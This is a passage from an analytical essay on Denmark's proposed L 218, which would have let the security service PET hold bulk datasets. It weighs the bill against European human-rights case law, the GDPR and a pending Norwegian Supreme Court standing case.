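The digital-rights association IT-Politisk Forening criticised most of this in its response to the draft bill, *Høringssvar vedr. ændring af lov om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)* (2025). The data protection rules that would not apply included data minimisation, the duty to hold no more data than the purpose requires, which is the rule that matters most for a database of people who are of no interest. The association also said that the third safeguard protects a person more when PET searches for her by name than when software searches everyone's data for a type of person. It compared the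 software search to opening every letter in the country to find suspicious ones, which it considered worse than opening one suspect's letters. It recommended dropping target discovery and keeping only general analyses of data in which codes replace names.

The ministry also had to justify including health data. It wrote that PET must be able to hold datasets without distinguishing between types of information, because nobody can survey so much data by hand and separating out the sensitive items would itself require further processing. This argument is reasonable for a million social media posts but not for a register, where an authority can leave out the diagnosis column before sending the data.

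### Does the Strasbourg test apply?

Justitsministeriet correctly noted that neither 2021 judgment dealt with data from open sources or other public authorities. It concluded that the special safeguards for bulk interception did not apply to most of what L 218 covered, although Article 8 in general did. IT-Politisk Forening replied that the interference is similar in scale, so the requirement for independent prior approval cannot be limited to communications. The association also argued that PET's double role as an intelligence service and a police authority made such approval even more necessary.

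The ministry has the stronger argument about what the court decided, but the court's reasons favour its critics. The judges wanted independent approval because the surveillance is secret, covers many people and leaves the service wide discretion that it could abuse. L 218 had all three features. The usual reply, that private messages deserve more protection than public comments, does not apply to hospital records.

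PET could receive processed collections from FE or foreign services. The ministry reasoned that bulk interception ends when the collecting service has selected the material and passed it on, so the recipient would not be carrying out bulk interception. But in *Big Brother Watch* the Strasbourg court also considered Britain's receipt of intercepted material from American intelligence. It held that a state that asks for such material must have safeguards for examining, storing, sharing and deleting it, with independent supervision and later review. Britain met that standard, and PET might well have met it too, but the ministry's assessment did not go through those requirements.

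The law must also be clear enough for people to understand when the state may collect data about them. IT-Politisk Forening argued that the "can have importance" threshold leaves PET too much discretion to pass this test. A British ruling gives the ministry some support. In 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal held that the agencies' bulk personal datasets had violated Article 8 for years because the public did not know they existed. It found the same practice lawful from March 2015, when the government acknowledged it and published its rules. L 218 would at least have put the power in a public statute with long explanatory notes. However, the tribunal ruled before the 2021 judgments, and by 2021 Britain had passed a law requiring a judge's approval.

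Chapter 4 discusses only one right, Article 8. IT-Politisk Forening objected that the bill did not address the effect on free speech, and the Strasbourg case closest to that of the woman in Odense suggests that it should have. John Catt, a British pensioner with no criminal record, had for years attended protests against an arms company in Brighton, where other people were sometimes violent. Police kept dozens of entries about him in a database on "domestic extremism". In 2019 the court found a violation of Article 8. It accepted that the police had reason to collect the information, but found that they had kept records of a peaceful man's political activity without a proper review and had refused to delete them. It was not persuaded that deletion would be too much work.

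Catt's case was about a file on a named man, so the ministry could argue that it differs from a dataset in which nobody has looked up the person concerned. That difference would no longer exist once a search returned the person's name.

The last Convention issue is Article 13, the right to an effective remedy. It arises because L 218 excluded the large datasets from the individual complaints procedure, partly to stop requests from exposing people's data to PET's staff. IT-Politisk Forening instead proposed a clause stating that PET may use what people write in a request only to answer it. This would have addressed the ministry's concern without removing the right.

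### EU law at the hospital door

The notes to L 218 state that the bill has no EU-law aspects, but in chapter 5 Justitsministeriet explains how the bill complies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is EU law. The explanation is needed because PET is exempt from the GDPR but the authorities that would supply it with data are not. A hospital that sends PET a register is processing personal data under the regulation.

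The GDPR allows such a transfer of health data if it is necessary for a substantial public interest, proportionate, and accompanied by specific safeguards in law. The Danish law on data in law enforcement allows transfers of sensitive data only when strictly necessary. The ministry considered that L 218 met both standards. It wrote that a dataset that "must be assumed to have importance" for PET's work carries a fairly concrete presumption of relevance, and that this satisfies the requirement of strict necessity.

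That step is the weakest in the assessment, because relevance and necessity are different tests. The tax records of every adult in Funen may well be relevant to finding a spy with unexplained income, but they are strictly necessary only if PET cannot find him with less data, for instance by asking the tax authority for the few cases that fit. The notes do list alternatives and proportionality among the factors PET should weigh, so the ministry could have made a better argument.

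IT-Politisk Forening argued that the EU's court could therefore examine PET's datasets indirectly, through the legality of the transfers. It cited *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), in which the court held that member states cannot escape EU law merely by calling a measure a matter of national security. Governments answer that the EU treaties leave national security to the states alone. The ministry's defence of L 218 complicates that answer because it relied on public safety and crime prevention as well as national security. The additional aims make the bill easier to justify under Article 8 but harder to keep outside EU law.

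### Who could go to court

People who cannot find out whether a service holds their data may also struggle to show a court that they are affected. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a case about Russia's phone-tapping system, the European Court of Human Rights held that people may sometimes challenge a secret surveillance law merely because it exists, if it could affect them and their own country offers no effective remedy. IT-Politisk Forening noted that neither the ministry's evaluation of the PET Act nor the draft bill discussed this judgment. By closing the complaints procedure to people in the datasets, L 218 might have made it easier for them to bring a case to the European court.

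Norway's Supreme Court is now considering the question of access. The Tinius Foundation, which owns the media group Schibsted, is suing the state over the surveillance powers of Etterretningstjenesten, Norway's foreign intelligence service, with support from several press organisations. Their arguments include the protection of journalists' sources. *Nå behandles E-tjenestens overvåkingsmetoder i Høyesterett* (Nejad, 2026) reports that the court heard part of the case on 24 November.

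That hearing concerned only midpoint collection, which takes communications in transit, and endpoint collection, which takes data from the devices or systems where it is stored. Oslo District Court had dismissed this part of the suit in 2025. The Supreme Court has to decide only whether the claimants are affected closely enough to sue over these methods, not whether the methods are lawful, and it does not appear to have ruled yet. The case also concerns a foreign intelligence service, not PST, the police security service that may store openly available information. A ruling for the foundation would not settle whether such a store is legal, but Norwegian claimants could cite it to get that question heard.
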